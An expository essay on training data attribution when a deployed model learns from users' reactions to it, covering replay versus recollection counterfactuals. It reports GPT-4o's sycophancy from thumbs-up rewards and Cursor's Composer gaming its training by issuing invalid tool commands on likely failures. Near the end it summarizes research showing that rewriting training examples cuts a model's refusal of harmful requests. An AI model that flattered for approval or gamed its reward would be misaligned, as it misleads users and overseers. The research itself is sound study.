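# What counts as the counterfactual when a deployed model's training data depends on its own past behavior

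## What does the influence of a training example mean, and why does a feedback loop complicate it?

Training data attribution is the study of how much individual pieces of training data contribute to what a model does. A model's behavior depends on its parameters, a large set of numbers that training adjusts using examples such as labeled photographs, pages of text, or conversations with users' ratings attached. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) names privacy, debugging and data curation as reasons to trace a model's behavior back to single examples. For example, someone who wants her records removed from a model may want to know what difference they made, and an engineer trying to fix a chatbot's unwanted behavior may want to find the conversations that led to it.

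A training example's influence is the difference between the actual model and a counterfactual one, the model that would have resulted if it had never learned from that example. When the training data are a fixed archive, the counterfactual model is easy to describe, although training it takes a lot of compute. It is harder to describe when the model keeps learning from its users, because they respond to what it does, so removing one example could also change the data it learns from later.

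### Leave-one-out influence

Call the example z. Train a model with z in the data, train a second model in the same way without it, and measure the same property f of both:

influence of z = f(model trained without z) − f(model trained with z)

This is the leave-one-out comparison. A negative result means that f is lower without z, so learning from z raised f. "In the same way" means that the two runs share the rest of the data, the order of the examples and the random numbers, because runs on identical data can end in different models if the order differs.

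The property f can be any measurable quantity of a model, such as its error on one test question, its accuracy on a whole exam, the probability that it gives a certain answer, or the average reward its behavior earns. A training example's influence depends on which property we measure. A medical article, for instance, might change a model's answers about drug doses a lot but its arithmetic hardly at all.

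Taken literally, the definition asks for one fresh training run per example, which nobody can afford for a data set of millions. Influence functions are the classic shortcut. Statisticians developed them decades ago to see how far one observation could sway an estimate, and Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning in 2017, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The idea is to work out what would happen if z counted very slightly less in training, and then to extrapolate in a straight line to z not counting at all:

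f(θ without z) − f(θ) ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters of the model trained on all n examples. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model does on z, and its gradient ∇L(z, θ) lists how fast that loss changes as each parameter changes. The Hessian H is a table of second derivatives of the average loss over the training data, and it describes how sharply that loss curves around θ. Multiplying by its inverse H⁻¹ converts the gradient for z into a change in the parameters. ∇f(θ) gives the effect of such a change on f, and the raised ᵀ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The factor 1/n appears because z is one of n examples.

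Suppose a model with a single parameter learns the average of the numbers 2, 4 and 9 by minimizing half the squared distance to them, and let f be that average. With all three numbers the average is 5, and without the 9 it is 3, so the leave-one-out influence of the 9 is −2. The gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula gives −4/3, or about −1.33. This estimate is poor because removing one of only three examples is a large change. With a hundred examples, a number that is 4 above the average has an exact influence of −4/99, and the formula gives −4/100.

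The derivation assumes that training has converged to a well-behaved minimum of the loss, but large neural networks seldom reach one. Rege cites work by Bae and colleagues, who found that influence-function calculations in practice often approximate something other than the result of retraining without the example. He concludes more generally that people have to say what a calculation approximates before they ask whether it is accurate.

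Both the definition and the shortcut implicitly assume that removing z leaves the other n − 1 examples unchanged. Other standard methods make the same assumption. TracIn follows the training run and adds up how much each update on z changed the loss on a test case. Data Shapley averages what z adds to many different subsets of the data. Rege identifies the structure that all of them share, in which one perturbs a training point and the later training data do not change in response. Newer methods that trace one particular run step by step share it too. In those, removing an early example changes the path of the parameters but not the data that arrive later.

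For an archive of photographs, it is harmless to assume that removing one example would leave the others unchanged, because what a model learned from one photo did not affect which others people took.

### How a deployed model shapes its own training data

Now suppose the model is a chat assistant, and the company behind it trains it on users' reactions to its answers. A user asks a question, the assistant answers, and the user reacts, perhaps by pressing a thumbs-up button, complaining, or just leaving. The company adds the answer and the reaction to the training data, and training on them makes some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely. The updated assistant then answers the next user, and the company adds that answer and the user's reaction to it to the data as well.

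As Rege describes, a single interaction in this loop has two effects. It changes the parameters directly, as any training example does, and the changed parameters alter what the assistant does next, which in turn alters the data that arrive later. Removing the interaction while keeping the other examples fixed therefore requires a factual assumption that later users would have behaved the same way towards a different assistant, which is often false.

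Performative feedback occurs when a deployed model's outputs change the data that arrives later. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) opens with the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that an economic forecast with enough authority would cause activity that altered the outcome it was meant to predict. Some predictions fulfill themselves, as when a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, displays it prominently, and gets the click. Others defeat themselves. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that sends a whole concert crowd down the quickest road home, which then jams.

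The formal theory dates from 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues introduced the distribution map. The map, D(θ), assigns to every possible model θ the distribution of data that would result from deploying it, whereas ordinary machine learning assumes one fixed source of data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner measure the strength of the feedback by its sensitivity, a number that limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the parameters. When the sensitivity is zero, deploying any model leads to the same distribution, and the theory reduces to the ordinary case, for which leave-one-out was designed.

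That theory is mostly about whole models and whole populations, such as which model a company should deploy or whether repeated retraining stabilizes. Attribution is about a single interaction and what followed from it, so it helps to know *how* the data depend on the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reproduces a useful classification of these dependencies by Pagan and colleagues. For example, a bank that lends on a model's advice learns who repays only among the people it approved, so the model's decisions determine which cases enter the next round of training. The bank may also charge a high rate to an applicant whom the model rates as risky, and the rate itself may push him into default. The decision then changes the outcome itself, not just which outcomes the bank observes.

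Both can happen with an assistant. Users can rate only the answers they receive, so an answer the assistant never gives gets no rating, and this alone is enough to undermine leave-one-out. A long run of flattery might also change what users expect and how they rate.

### Two deployed cases

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training method, reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and an adjustment makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment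 was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". An earlier notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Users' approval also played a part in the decision to launch. Before the launch, OpenAI tested the new model on a small share of users and looked at aggregate measures, including thumbs ratings. Those users seemed to like the model, and OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off.

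The episode shows a large company feeding users' reactions into the training of the model those users go on to use, but it is weaker evidence for a full loop than people sometimes assume. OpenAI changed several things at once, including the use of memory and fresher data, and gave no separate figure for the effect of the ratings. Its account also stops at the changed model and does not describe a further round of training on reactions to the sycophantic answers. In August of that year, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) stated that the company had "changed how we use feedback", without explaining how. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that GPT-4o has been retired and that OpenAI claims GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds.

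The code editor Cursor has a tighter feedback loop. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer accepts the suggestion with a keystroke or ignores it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day and that the company trains it on which suggestions people accept and reject. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is a, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75a − 0.25(1 − a), or a − 0.25. Training therefore favors showing a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is above 25%, and showing nothing otherwise.

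The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Users can accept or reject only the suggestions they see, so the new Tab would collect different data than the old one, even from the same programmers on the same day. Cursor's method depends on this fresh data because the mathematics behind the update holds only for suggestions from the current version of the model. After each update, the company has to release the new version to users and observe how they respond.

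Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports a clear case of performative feedback. The training pipeline originally discarded any interaction in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Invalid commands were therefore never penalised, and Composer learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. Its outputs thus determined which of its failures reached the training data. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid commands and counting them as bad examples.

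It is less certain whether Composer's loop still runs. Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, now lists Grok under its models. When Cursor described the training of Grok 4.6 in August 2026, it mentioned regenerated example solutions and a wide range of practice tasks. The Composer post is best read as a record of what the company was doing in the spring.

The two companies' loops run at very different speeds. Jain says that releasing a new version of Tab and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and Jackson and colleagues shipped a new Composer as often as every five hours. At Tab's rate, a suggestion that someone accepts on Monday morning could affect a dozen successive versions by Tuesday. OpenAI, by contrast, counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. A talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026) describes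 this slower cycle in general terms, in which people use a release, their feedback improves the data for the next round, and one big training run follows another.

The speed of the feedback loop affects who can influence whom. In a slow loop, the parameters do not change between releases, so one user's rating cannot affect another user's answers until the next release, when it is combined with everyone else's ratings. In a fast loop, the rating can affect other users' answers the same afternoon, and their reactions can spread the effect further.

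### Ana, Ben and the flattering assistant

An invented assistant, much simpler than any of these products, makes the difficulty easy to calculate. It can answer in only two ways. With probability p it flatters the user, and otherwise it is blunt. It learns after every single interaction:

- A thumbs-up on a flattering answer raises p by 0.2.
- A thumbs-up on a blunt answer lowers p by 0.2.
- Without a thumbs-up, p stays where it is.

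Users approve of flattering answers with probability 0.8 and of blunt ones with probability 0.4. These probabilities never change, so the assistant affects its later data only through the answers it gives. A step of 0.2 is unrealistically large, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Jackson and colleagues gather billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, for each update of Composer, and one person's reaction is a tiny fraction of them.

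The assistant starts at p = 0.5. Two people use it, Ana and then Ben, and this is what happens:

| User | p before | Answer | Reaction | p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | flattering | thumbs-up | 0.7 |
| Ben | 0.7 | flattering | thumbs-up | 0.9 |

Let f be the final value of p, the chance that the next person through the door gets flattered. It stands at 0.9.

Ben's row looks just like Ana's, and a log of the two interactions would show two equal steps. But Ben met an assistant that had already learned from Ana. His chance of getting a flattering answer and approving of it was 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Had the assistant still been at 0.5, that chance would have been 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Leave-one-out means training again without Ana's interaction and comparing the results, but it does not specify whether Ben's thumbs-up stays in the data or the altered assistant has to answer him afresh.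 How much of the final 0.9 is due to Ana depends on that choice.

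## Should the later data stay fixed or be collected again?

To train the assistant again without Ana's interaction, we have to decide whether to keep Ben's interaction fixed or collect it again. Rege defines both options precisely for a system that learns over a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the learner receives an interaction and then updates on it. The probability of each interaction may depend on the learner's current state and on everything that has happened so far. A learning weight scales each update. A weight of 1 gives the normal update, and a weight of 0 means that the learner receives the interaction but does not learn from it. To measure the influence of one interaction, we change its weight and leave the others at 1.

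Under replay, the later data stay as they were. The altered learner goes through the recorded interactions in order and updates on each one, although it never interacted with the users who produced them. Under recollection, the data stay fixed only up to and including the interaction in question. The altered learner then goes back into service, gives its own answers and learns from the responses it gets. Chance affects those responses, so recollection can produce many different final models. Rege therefore compares the average f that the altered learner would reach with the average f that the unaltered learner would reach from the same past.

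We fix the past up to the end of Ana's interaction because changing her learning weight cannot affect anything before then. The assistant updates only after her interaction is over, so the flattering answer she received and her thumbs-up are equally likely in both versions, which makes them a fair common starting point. If we also fixed Ben's interaction, nothing would be left to chance, and we would be back at replay. If we let Ana's interaction vary, we would be averaging over everything she might have done, and the result would no longer be about the interaction that took place.

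Rege's influences have the opposite sign to those from the leave-one-out formula. They measure the change in f from less learning to more, so a positive number means that learning from the interaction raised f. The calculations below use Rege's sign convention unless otherwise noted.

### Ana's influence under each choice

In replay, without Ana's update, the assistant is still at p = 0.5 when it trains on Ben's recorded interaction, a flattering answer with a thumbs-up. This interaction raises p to 0.7. The real assistant ended at 0.9, so the replay influence of Ana's interaction is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, the same amount that her own update added.

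The calculation takes more work when the later data is collected again, because Ben's interaction could have gone in four ways, and their probabilities depend on which assistant he uses. The assistant flatters him with probability 0.7 if it was trained on Ana's data and 0.5 if it was not.

| Ben's interaction | Probability with Ana's update | Final p with it | Probability without Ana's update | Final p without it |
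|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering, thumbs-up | 0.56 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.7 |
| Flattering, no thumbs-up | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Blunt, thumbs-up | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.3 |
| Blunt, no thumbs-up | 0.18 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.5 |

Multiplying each final value by its probability and adding up gives the two averages:

with Ana's update: 0.56 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.7 + 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 0.7 = 0.788

without Ana's update: 0.40 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.3 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.54

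The recollection influence is 0.788 − 0.54 = 0.248, which is 0.048 more than replay. This extra amount is the future-law correction, the part of the effect that comes from changed probabilities of later data. (The "law" is the probability distribution over what happens next.)

The 0.048 comes from the difference between the two probability columns. Learning from Ana raises the chance that Ben causes a step up from 0.40 to 0.56 and lowers the chance that he causes a step down from 0.20 to 0.12. Each step is 0.2, so the correction is 0.16 × 0.2 + 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.048. Ana's thumbs-up made the assistant more flattering, and a more flattering assistant is more likely to get approval for flattery.

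Ana's influence is the average final value with her update, 0.788, minus the average without it, 0.54, which gives 0.248. Subtracting 0.54 from the real final value, 0.9, gives 0.36 instead, because it compares a single outcome with an average over four. The extra 0.112 is due to how Ben's interaction happened to turn out. If Ben had got a blunt answer and liked it, the assistant would have ended at 0.5, and the same subtraction would give 0.5 − 0.54 = −0.04. Ana's thumbs-up would then seem to have made the assistant *less* flattering, although nothing about her interaction had changed.

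### When the two choices agree

The correction exists only because Ben's answer came from the assistant that Ana had changed. Suppose instead that Ben talks to a separate assistant that never learns and flatters half the time, and that our assistant trains on the transcript. Ben's four possible interactions then have the same probabilities whether or not our assistant learned from Ana, and on average they raise p by 0.04. The average final value is 0.74 with Ana's update and 0.54 without it, a difference of 0.2, as under replay.

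Rege proves the general version. If, after the interaction in question, the probabilities of later interactions no longer depend on the learner's state, then changing the learning weight can still change how the later data affect the learner, but not which later data arrive. The recollection influence then equals the replay influence averaged over the possible later logs. The photo archive meets this condition, which explains why the standard attribution methods never required a distinction between the two influences.

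In Ana's example, replay gives 0.2 on every possible log because every step has the same fixed size, so averaging changes nothing. In most real systems, the size of an update depends on the current parameters, so an early change can matter a lot on one later log and hardly at all on another. Replay on the log that actually arrived can then differ from the average even without feedback. A gap between a single replay and a recollection experiment therefore may not be entirely due to feedback.

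### The general decomposition

In Ana's case we could compare whole averages. Rege's main decomposition theorem deals instead with a very small change in the learning weight, just as influence functions do for a fixed data set. It measures how fast the average final f changes as the weight rises from its normal value of 1:

recollection influence = E[replay influence | h] + Σ Q̇(c | h) · F(θ(h, c))

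Here h is the history up to and including the interaction in question, and c is one possible continuation, a complete log of what happens afterwards. The replay influence is the rate at which the final f changes when the log is held fixed. The expression E[… | h] averages that rate over all continuations, weighted by their probabilities under the real, unaltered learner. This average is the first term, averaged replay.

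The sum over all continuations is the future-law correction. Q̇(c | h) is the rate at which the probability of continuation c changes as the learning weight rises, so it is positive for continuations that become more likely and negative for those that become less likely. F(θ(h, c)) is the final f that the unaltered learner reaches after h and c. The correction is therefore large and positive when raising the learning weight shifts probability towards continuations that end in a high f.

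The proof uses the product rule from calculus. The average final f is the sum, over all continuations, of each continuation's probability times its final value, and both factors depend on the learning weight. Differentiating only the final values gives averaged replay, and differentiating only the probabilities gives the correction. The correction is zero when the probabilities do not respond to the weight. It is also zero when every continuation leads to the same final value, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and their rates of change therefore add up to zero.

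Ana's numbers fit the theorem exactly. Raising her learning weight changes the probabilities of Ben's four interactions at the rates 0.16, 0.04, −0.08 and −0.12, in the order of the table. The final values that go with them are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7:

0.16 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.7 − 0.08 × 0.5 − 0.12 × 0.7 = 0.048

In this example, the rate of change equals the full difference because the average final p is a straight-line function of Ana's weight. In general the function is curved, and the theorem then describes the effect of a small change in the weight rather than complete removal.

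### When replay and recollection have opposite signs

In Ana's case the two choices give results that differ by about a quarter of the smaller figure, so replay might be acceptable as a rough answer. Rege proves that the two choices can also give opposite directions for the influence. His proof uses a two-armed bandit, a learner that repeatedly chooses between two options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the one it chose.

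Let p be the probability that the learner pulls arm 1. The learner tracks the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are zero when p is one half. A reward from arm 1 adds η/p to the log-odds, where η is the step size, and a reward from arm 0 subtracts η/(1 − p). A pull without a reward leaves them unchanged. Dividing by the probability of the pull, called importance weighting, compensates for the learner seldom seeing the rewards of an arm it seldom pulls.

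Suppose that the learner starts at p = 1/4 with a step size of (ln 3)/4, pulls arm 1 and gets a reward. This adds ln 3 to log-odds of −ln 3, so the learner enters the second round at p = 1/2. In the second round the step size is 2. Arm 1 always pays, and arm 0 pays 95% of the time. Three things can happen:

| Second round | Probability | Final p |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1, reward | 0.5 | 0.982 |
| Arm 0, reward | 0.475 | 0.018 |
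| Arm 0, no reward | 0.025 | 0.5 |

Let f be the final p. With these values, Rege's formulas give the first interaction an averaged replay influence of about −0.012 and a recollection influence of about +0.246. Under replay, learning more from a rewarded pull of arm 1 makes the learner slightly less likely to pull arm 1 in the end, while under recollection it makes the learner much more likely to do so.

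To see why, suppose the learner had learned slightly more from the first round and entered the second at p = 0.51 instead of 0.50, with the second-round log kept fixed. If the log records a rewarded pull of arm 1, the learner starts with log-odds 0.04 higher, but the jump shrinks from 2/0.50 = 4 to 2/0.51 ≈ 3.92, so it ends a little lower, at 0.9813 instead of 0.9820. If the log records a rewarded pull of arm 0, the downward jump grows from 4 to about 4.08, and the learner again ends a little lower. It ends higher only if the log records an unrewarded pull of arm 0, which happens one time in forty. On average, the final p falls by about 0.0004.

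When the later data is collected again, the same small changes occur, but the probability that the learner pulls arm 1 in the second round also rises by 0.01. This shifts probability from outcomes where the final p averages about 0.04 to one where it is 0.98, adding about 0.0094 to the average final p. The favorable jump is slightly smaller, but it is also noticeably more likely, which has a much larger effect on the average.

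Averaged replay and recollection also give opposite signs when the first update is removed entirely. The learner then enters the second round at p = 1/4, and the full difference between learning and not learning is about −0.004 under averaged replay and +0.237 under recollection.

Rege explains the result differently in his discussion, but that explanation cannot apply to his proof. He says the learner pulls the worse arm, gets no reward, and therefore moves towards the better arm, a correction that replay misses. Under the update rule, however, an unrewarded pull does not change the learner, and the first interaction in the proof is a rewarded pull of the better arm. The theorem is unaffected, but the self-correction explanation is not evidence for it.

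The example also relies on a very large step, which takes the learner from even odds to near certainty in one round. At this midpoint, any second-round step size below 1 makes averaged replay positive, and Rege shows that with small enough steps, the gap between the two influences shrinks with the square of the step size. So the theorem shows that replay can get the direction wrong, but it doesn't establish how often that happens in practice.

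### Direct effects and total effects

Direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs, as in a classic medical example that Pearl recalls in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013; first appeared in 2001). Doctors suspected a birth-control pill of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also causes clots, and the pill prevents pregnancies. The pill might therefore promote clots directly while reducing them indirectly, and its total effect could be to increase or decrease them.

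Researchers in this field, mediation analysis, study how much of a cause's effect passes through some intermediate variable, the mediator. In the attribution problem the cause is whether the assistant learned from Ana, the mediator is the whole of the later log, and the outcome is the final f. Recollection measures the total effect. Averaged replay measures what Pearl calls the natural direct effect, the effect of changing the cause while the mediator keeps the values it would have had anyway. (Robins and Greenland had formalized it in 1992 as the "pure" direct effect, as *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) recounts.) When nothing else affects both the cause and the mediator, Pearl's formula is

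natural direct effect = Σ [E(Y | x, z) − E(Y | x*, z)] · P(z | x*)

where Y is the outcome, x* is the original state of affairs, x is the changed one, and z runs over the values of the mediator. For Ana, x* means learning from her and x means not learning from her. The probabilities P(z | x*) are those of Ben's interactions with the assistant that did learn. If the altered assistant trained on interactions with those probabilities, it would end at an average of 0.588. The direct effect of removing Ana's update is then 0.588 − 0.788 = −0.2, and moving from the real assistant's data to the altered assistant's own data takes the average from 0.588 down to 0.54, which is the remaining −0.048.

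For complete removal, this division depends on whose data we hold fixed. We could equally average the replay difference over the data that the *altered* learner would have collected. That changes nothing in Ana's example, because every step is 0.2, but in the bandit example it changes the averaged replay difference from −0.004 to +0.002. This is consistent with Pearl's theorem on total, direct and indirect effects, under which the direct and indirect effects of a change need not add up to the total. To get the total, we have to combine the direct effect with the indirect effect of the *reverse* change. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and whom the treatment helps only if she takes aspirin. The treatment has no natural direct effect on her, because without it she takes no aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing for her, the indirect effect is also zero, yet the treatment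 cures her. Rege's use of the real learner's data is only a convention, though a sensible one, since that is the log somebody has.

Mediation analysis also helps in choosing which effect to estimate. Pearl favors direct effects because they are stable. The pill's direct effect on clotting is the same for women who are likely to become pregnant and for women who are not, so researchers can carry it from one population to another. The direct effect of Ana's step is stable in the same way. If users approved of everything half as often, with probability 0.4 for flattering answers and 0.2 for blunt ones, the future-law correction would fall from 0.048 to 0.024, but replay would still give 0.2. An engineer who wants to know whether the update rule overreacts to a single thumbs-up should use replay, because its result does not depend on which users came next.

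Replay also suits questions of responsibility. In a discrimination case that Pearl quotes, the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Replay likewise attributes to Ana only the effect of her own interaction, and to Ben only the effect of his. In the example, each share is 0.2, and together they account for the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Under recollection, Ben's share is still 0.2 because nobody comes after him, but Ana's is 0.248 because it includes the effect of making an interaction like Ben's more likely. The two shares then add up to more than the actual rise.

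Recollection is the better choice when someone has to make a decision. A health service deciding whether to offer a drug wants to know how patients will fare, including the effects of anything else they take because of it. Similarly, a company may be deciding whether to let its assistant learn from thumbs-ups like Ana's. If it relies on replay, it misses how approval for flattery produces more flattery to approve of, which may be what it is worried about. A debugging team asking how a chatbot became so sycophantic usually needs recollection too, since it wants to know what the early interactions led to.

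Doctors have trouble measuring natural direct effects because they cannot test the same patient both with and without the treatment. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) adds that such an effect is empirically meaningful only if researchers explain how someone could carry out the intervention. This is easy with software, because a company can train a second copy of the model in the background on the deployed model's log, leave Ana out, and never show the copy to users. The resulting comparison is an exact replay. Recollection requires knowing how users would have reacted to answers they never got, which a log supplies only under certain conditions.

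### The precursor in online advertising

Rege credits earlier work on search advertising with the idea that a learning system's counterfactuals have to specify who reacts to the change. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, studied the system that placed ads on Microsoft's search engine Bing. Its statistical models estimated how likely users were to click on each ad, and those estimates helped determine which ads appeared and what advertisers paid. The choice of ads also affected how willing users were to come back, how much advertisers bid later, and what data the company had for training later models.

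Bottou and his co-authors wanted to use existing data to find out how the system would have performed with a different scoring model. They found this question incomplete and added the words "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". This counterfactual lies between replay and recollection. The altered system may display different ads on a page and receive different clicks, but these changes do not affect other pages, because Bottou and his co-authors treat each page as a separate trial. They call this the isolation assumption.

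They acknowledged that no company could really swap the model without provoking reactions. They thought a counterfactual could still assume no reactions, because the swap itself did not happen either, and a counterfactual may describe any alternative world as long as the description is clear. But they insisted on monitoring this assumption, because a system can raise its revenue for a while by annoying its users. They therefore advised tracking measures besides revenue, such as human judges' ratings of ad relevance, as signs of the longer-term reactions that the calculation left out.

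Bottou and colleagues asked about replacing a whole model, and Rege's contribution is to ask the question about a single training interaction. The example from Bottou and colleagues is still useful for attribution because it shows that there are options besides keeping the later data fixed or collecting it again. Rege describes a range of intermediate cases, in which the altered learner collects its own data for a limited number of rounds.

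### Regret and policy regret

Researchers who study online learning, in which a system learns while making a series of decisions, met the same ambiguity when they tried to measure a learner's performance. Their usual measure is regret. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses an action, and the environment determines its loss, a number between 0 and 1. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best alternative, often the best single action repeated in every round.

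The difficulty arises when the environment reacts to what the learner does. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, pointed out that ordinary regret evaluates the alternative action in each round against an environment that is still reacting to the learner's original actions. It corresponds to a peculiar situation in which the learner secretly plays something else and the environment fails to notice. They proposed policy regret instead, in which the environment reacts to the alternative from the start. If x₁, …, xₜ are the learner's actions, y is the alternative and fₜ is the loss in round t, the two quantities compare the learner's loss with different things:

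ordinary regret compares with: fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

policy regret compares with: fₜ(y, …, y, y)

Ordinary regret resembles replay because it holds the environment's reactions fixed, while policy regret resembles collecting the data again because it lets those reactions change. The two regrets are equal when the loss depends only on the current action, just as replaying the data and collecting it again give the same result when the later data do not depend on the learner. The analogy is imperfect because regret swaps actions and attribution swaps an update, but both involve the same decision about what to hold fixed.

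Arora and colleagues showed that the choice can have absurd consequences. Suppose the environment always responds to a certain action by giving every action the maximum loss in the next round. A learner that keeps repeating that action has almost no ordinary regret, because all the alternatives look equally bad in each round, even though the learner's own behavior caused the losses. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), a follow-up to their paper, likewise holds that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the environment adapts.

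This argument applies only partly to replay. Arora and colleagues object that nobody could play the alternative in secret, but a company can train a copy of its model in secret on the deployed model's log, so replay describes a situation that someone can bring about. It misleads in the same way as ordinary regret only when someone takes it to show what would have happened had the deployed model been different.

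Arora and colleagues also proved that if the environment has unlimited memory, no learner can guarantee that its policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The proof uses an environment whose losses depend only on the learner's first action. There is some action that the learner chooses first with probability q greater than zero. If the learner does choose it, the environment imposes a loss of 1 in every later round, and otherwise it imposes no loss. With q = 1/2 and a thousand rounds, the expected total loss is about 500, while a learner that had consistently played a different action would have lost nothing. The ordinary regret is zero, because within each round every action would have led to the same loss. A single early action can thus determine all later losses without affecting a comparison that holds the environment's reactions fixed.

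The problem is easier if the environment's response depends only on the last m actions. The learner can then divide the rounds into blocks, repeat one action throughout each block, and update once at the end on the block's average loss. After the first m rounds of a block, the losses no longer depend on actions from earlier blocks, so the remaining rounds measure the loss that the current action would produce if the learner always played it. With blocks of 100 rounds and m = 1, earlier blocks affect only 1% of the rounds. For a learner choosing among a fixed set of arms, Arora and colleagues obtained a policy regret that grows no faster than T^(2/3), compared with the square root of T for the ordinary regret of the algorithm they started from. The average policy regret per round therefore goes to zero as T increases. They did not know whether T^(2/3) was the best possible rate.

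For attribution, however, a forgetful environment is not enough. Ana's interaction affects Ben through the assistant's changed p, even though he has never heard of her. When a model trains on its own interactions, its parameters are part of the loop's memory, and they can carry the effect of an early interaction forward even if every user arrives with no memory of earlier interactions.

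## What exactly is taken away when an interaction is removed?

So far, removing Ana's interaction has meant setting its learning weight to zero. She still got her flattering answer and pressed thumbs-up, but the assistant did not learn from it. "Without Ana's interaction" could also mean that she never used the assistant, that a typical user took her place, or that her interaction stayed in the data with different content. The final p depends on which meaning we choose.

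### Skipping, erasing, replacing and rewriting

Skipping the update changes only what the assistant learned, so anything Ana did because of her conversation still happens. Under recollection, this gives an influence of 0.788 − 0.54 = 0.248, as calculated above.

Suppose Ana recommended the assistant to Ben, which raised the probability that he approves of flattery from 0.6 to 0.8. If we skip the update, Ben still hears the recommendation, so the averages are the same as before. If we erase the whole event, Ben hears no recommendation and uses an assistant at p = 0.5. He then causes a step up with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and a step down with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the average final p is 0.5 + 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.52. The influence is 0.788 − 0.52 = 0.268. The additional 0.02 comes from Ana's recommendation, and no learning weight can remove it because a learning weight controls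 only what the model learns.

We could also replace Ana's interaction with a fresh draw, in which the assistant at p = 0.5 serves a random user. We assume that Ben still approves of flattery with probability 0.8.

| Replacement interaction | Probability | p before Ben | Average final p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering, thumbs-up | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.788 |
| No thumbs-up | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Blunt, thumbs-up | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.292 |

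The weighted average is 0.5896, so the influence is 0.788 − 0.5896, or about 0.198. This is less than 0.248 because a typical interaction also makes the assistant a little more flattering. Skipping compares learning from Ana with learning from nobody, while a fresh draw compares it with learning from an average user. A company should calculate the effect of skipping if it would train on one interaction fewer, and the effect of a fresh draw if it would replace the interaction with another user's data.

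Rewriting keeps Ana's question in the data but changes what follows it. If the altered record showed a blunt answer with a thumbs-up, the assistant would move to p = 0.3 before Ben, and the average final p would be 0.292. That is 0.496 below the real assistant's average, twice the effect of skipping. The effect is larger because this rewrite adds a step towards bluntness as well as withholding the step towards flattery.

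### An experiment on rewriting

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested how much this choice matters in real language models. They fine-tuned four small open-weight models (1 to 7 billion parameters) on instruction-response pairs and measured abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used influence functions to rank the training examples by predicted effect on abstention, then took examples from both ends of the ranking.

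They then changed the selected 2.5% of the training data by deleting the examples, doubling their weight, or replacing only the responses with ones that either abstained or answered. Each time, they retrained from the same base model with the examples in the same order. They also made the same changes to randomly chosen examples, to check whether changing the examples selected by the ranking had a different effect.

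Rewriting the selected examples changed abstention in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random ones. Deleting examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction, and other weights showed no consistent pattern either.

Luo and colleagues found a similar contrast when they tested one of the models on refusing harmful requests. After normal training, it scored 0.841 on the HarmBench safety test. Doubling the weight of examples that were supposed to strengthen refusal lowered the score to 0.816, and doubling the weight of those that were supposed to weaken it raised the score to 0.863. Rewriting the examples meant to strengthen refusal so that they discouraged it cut the score to 0.416. Rewriting random examples the same way cut it to 0.631, so about half of the drop would have occurred without using the influence ranking to choose examples.

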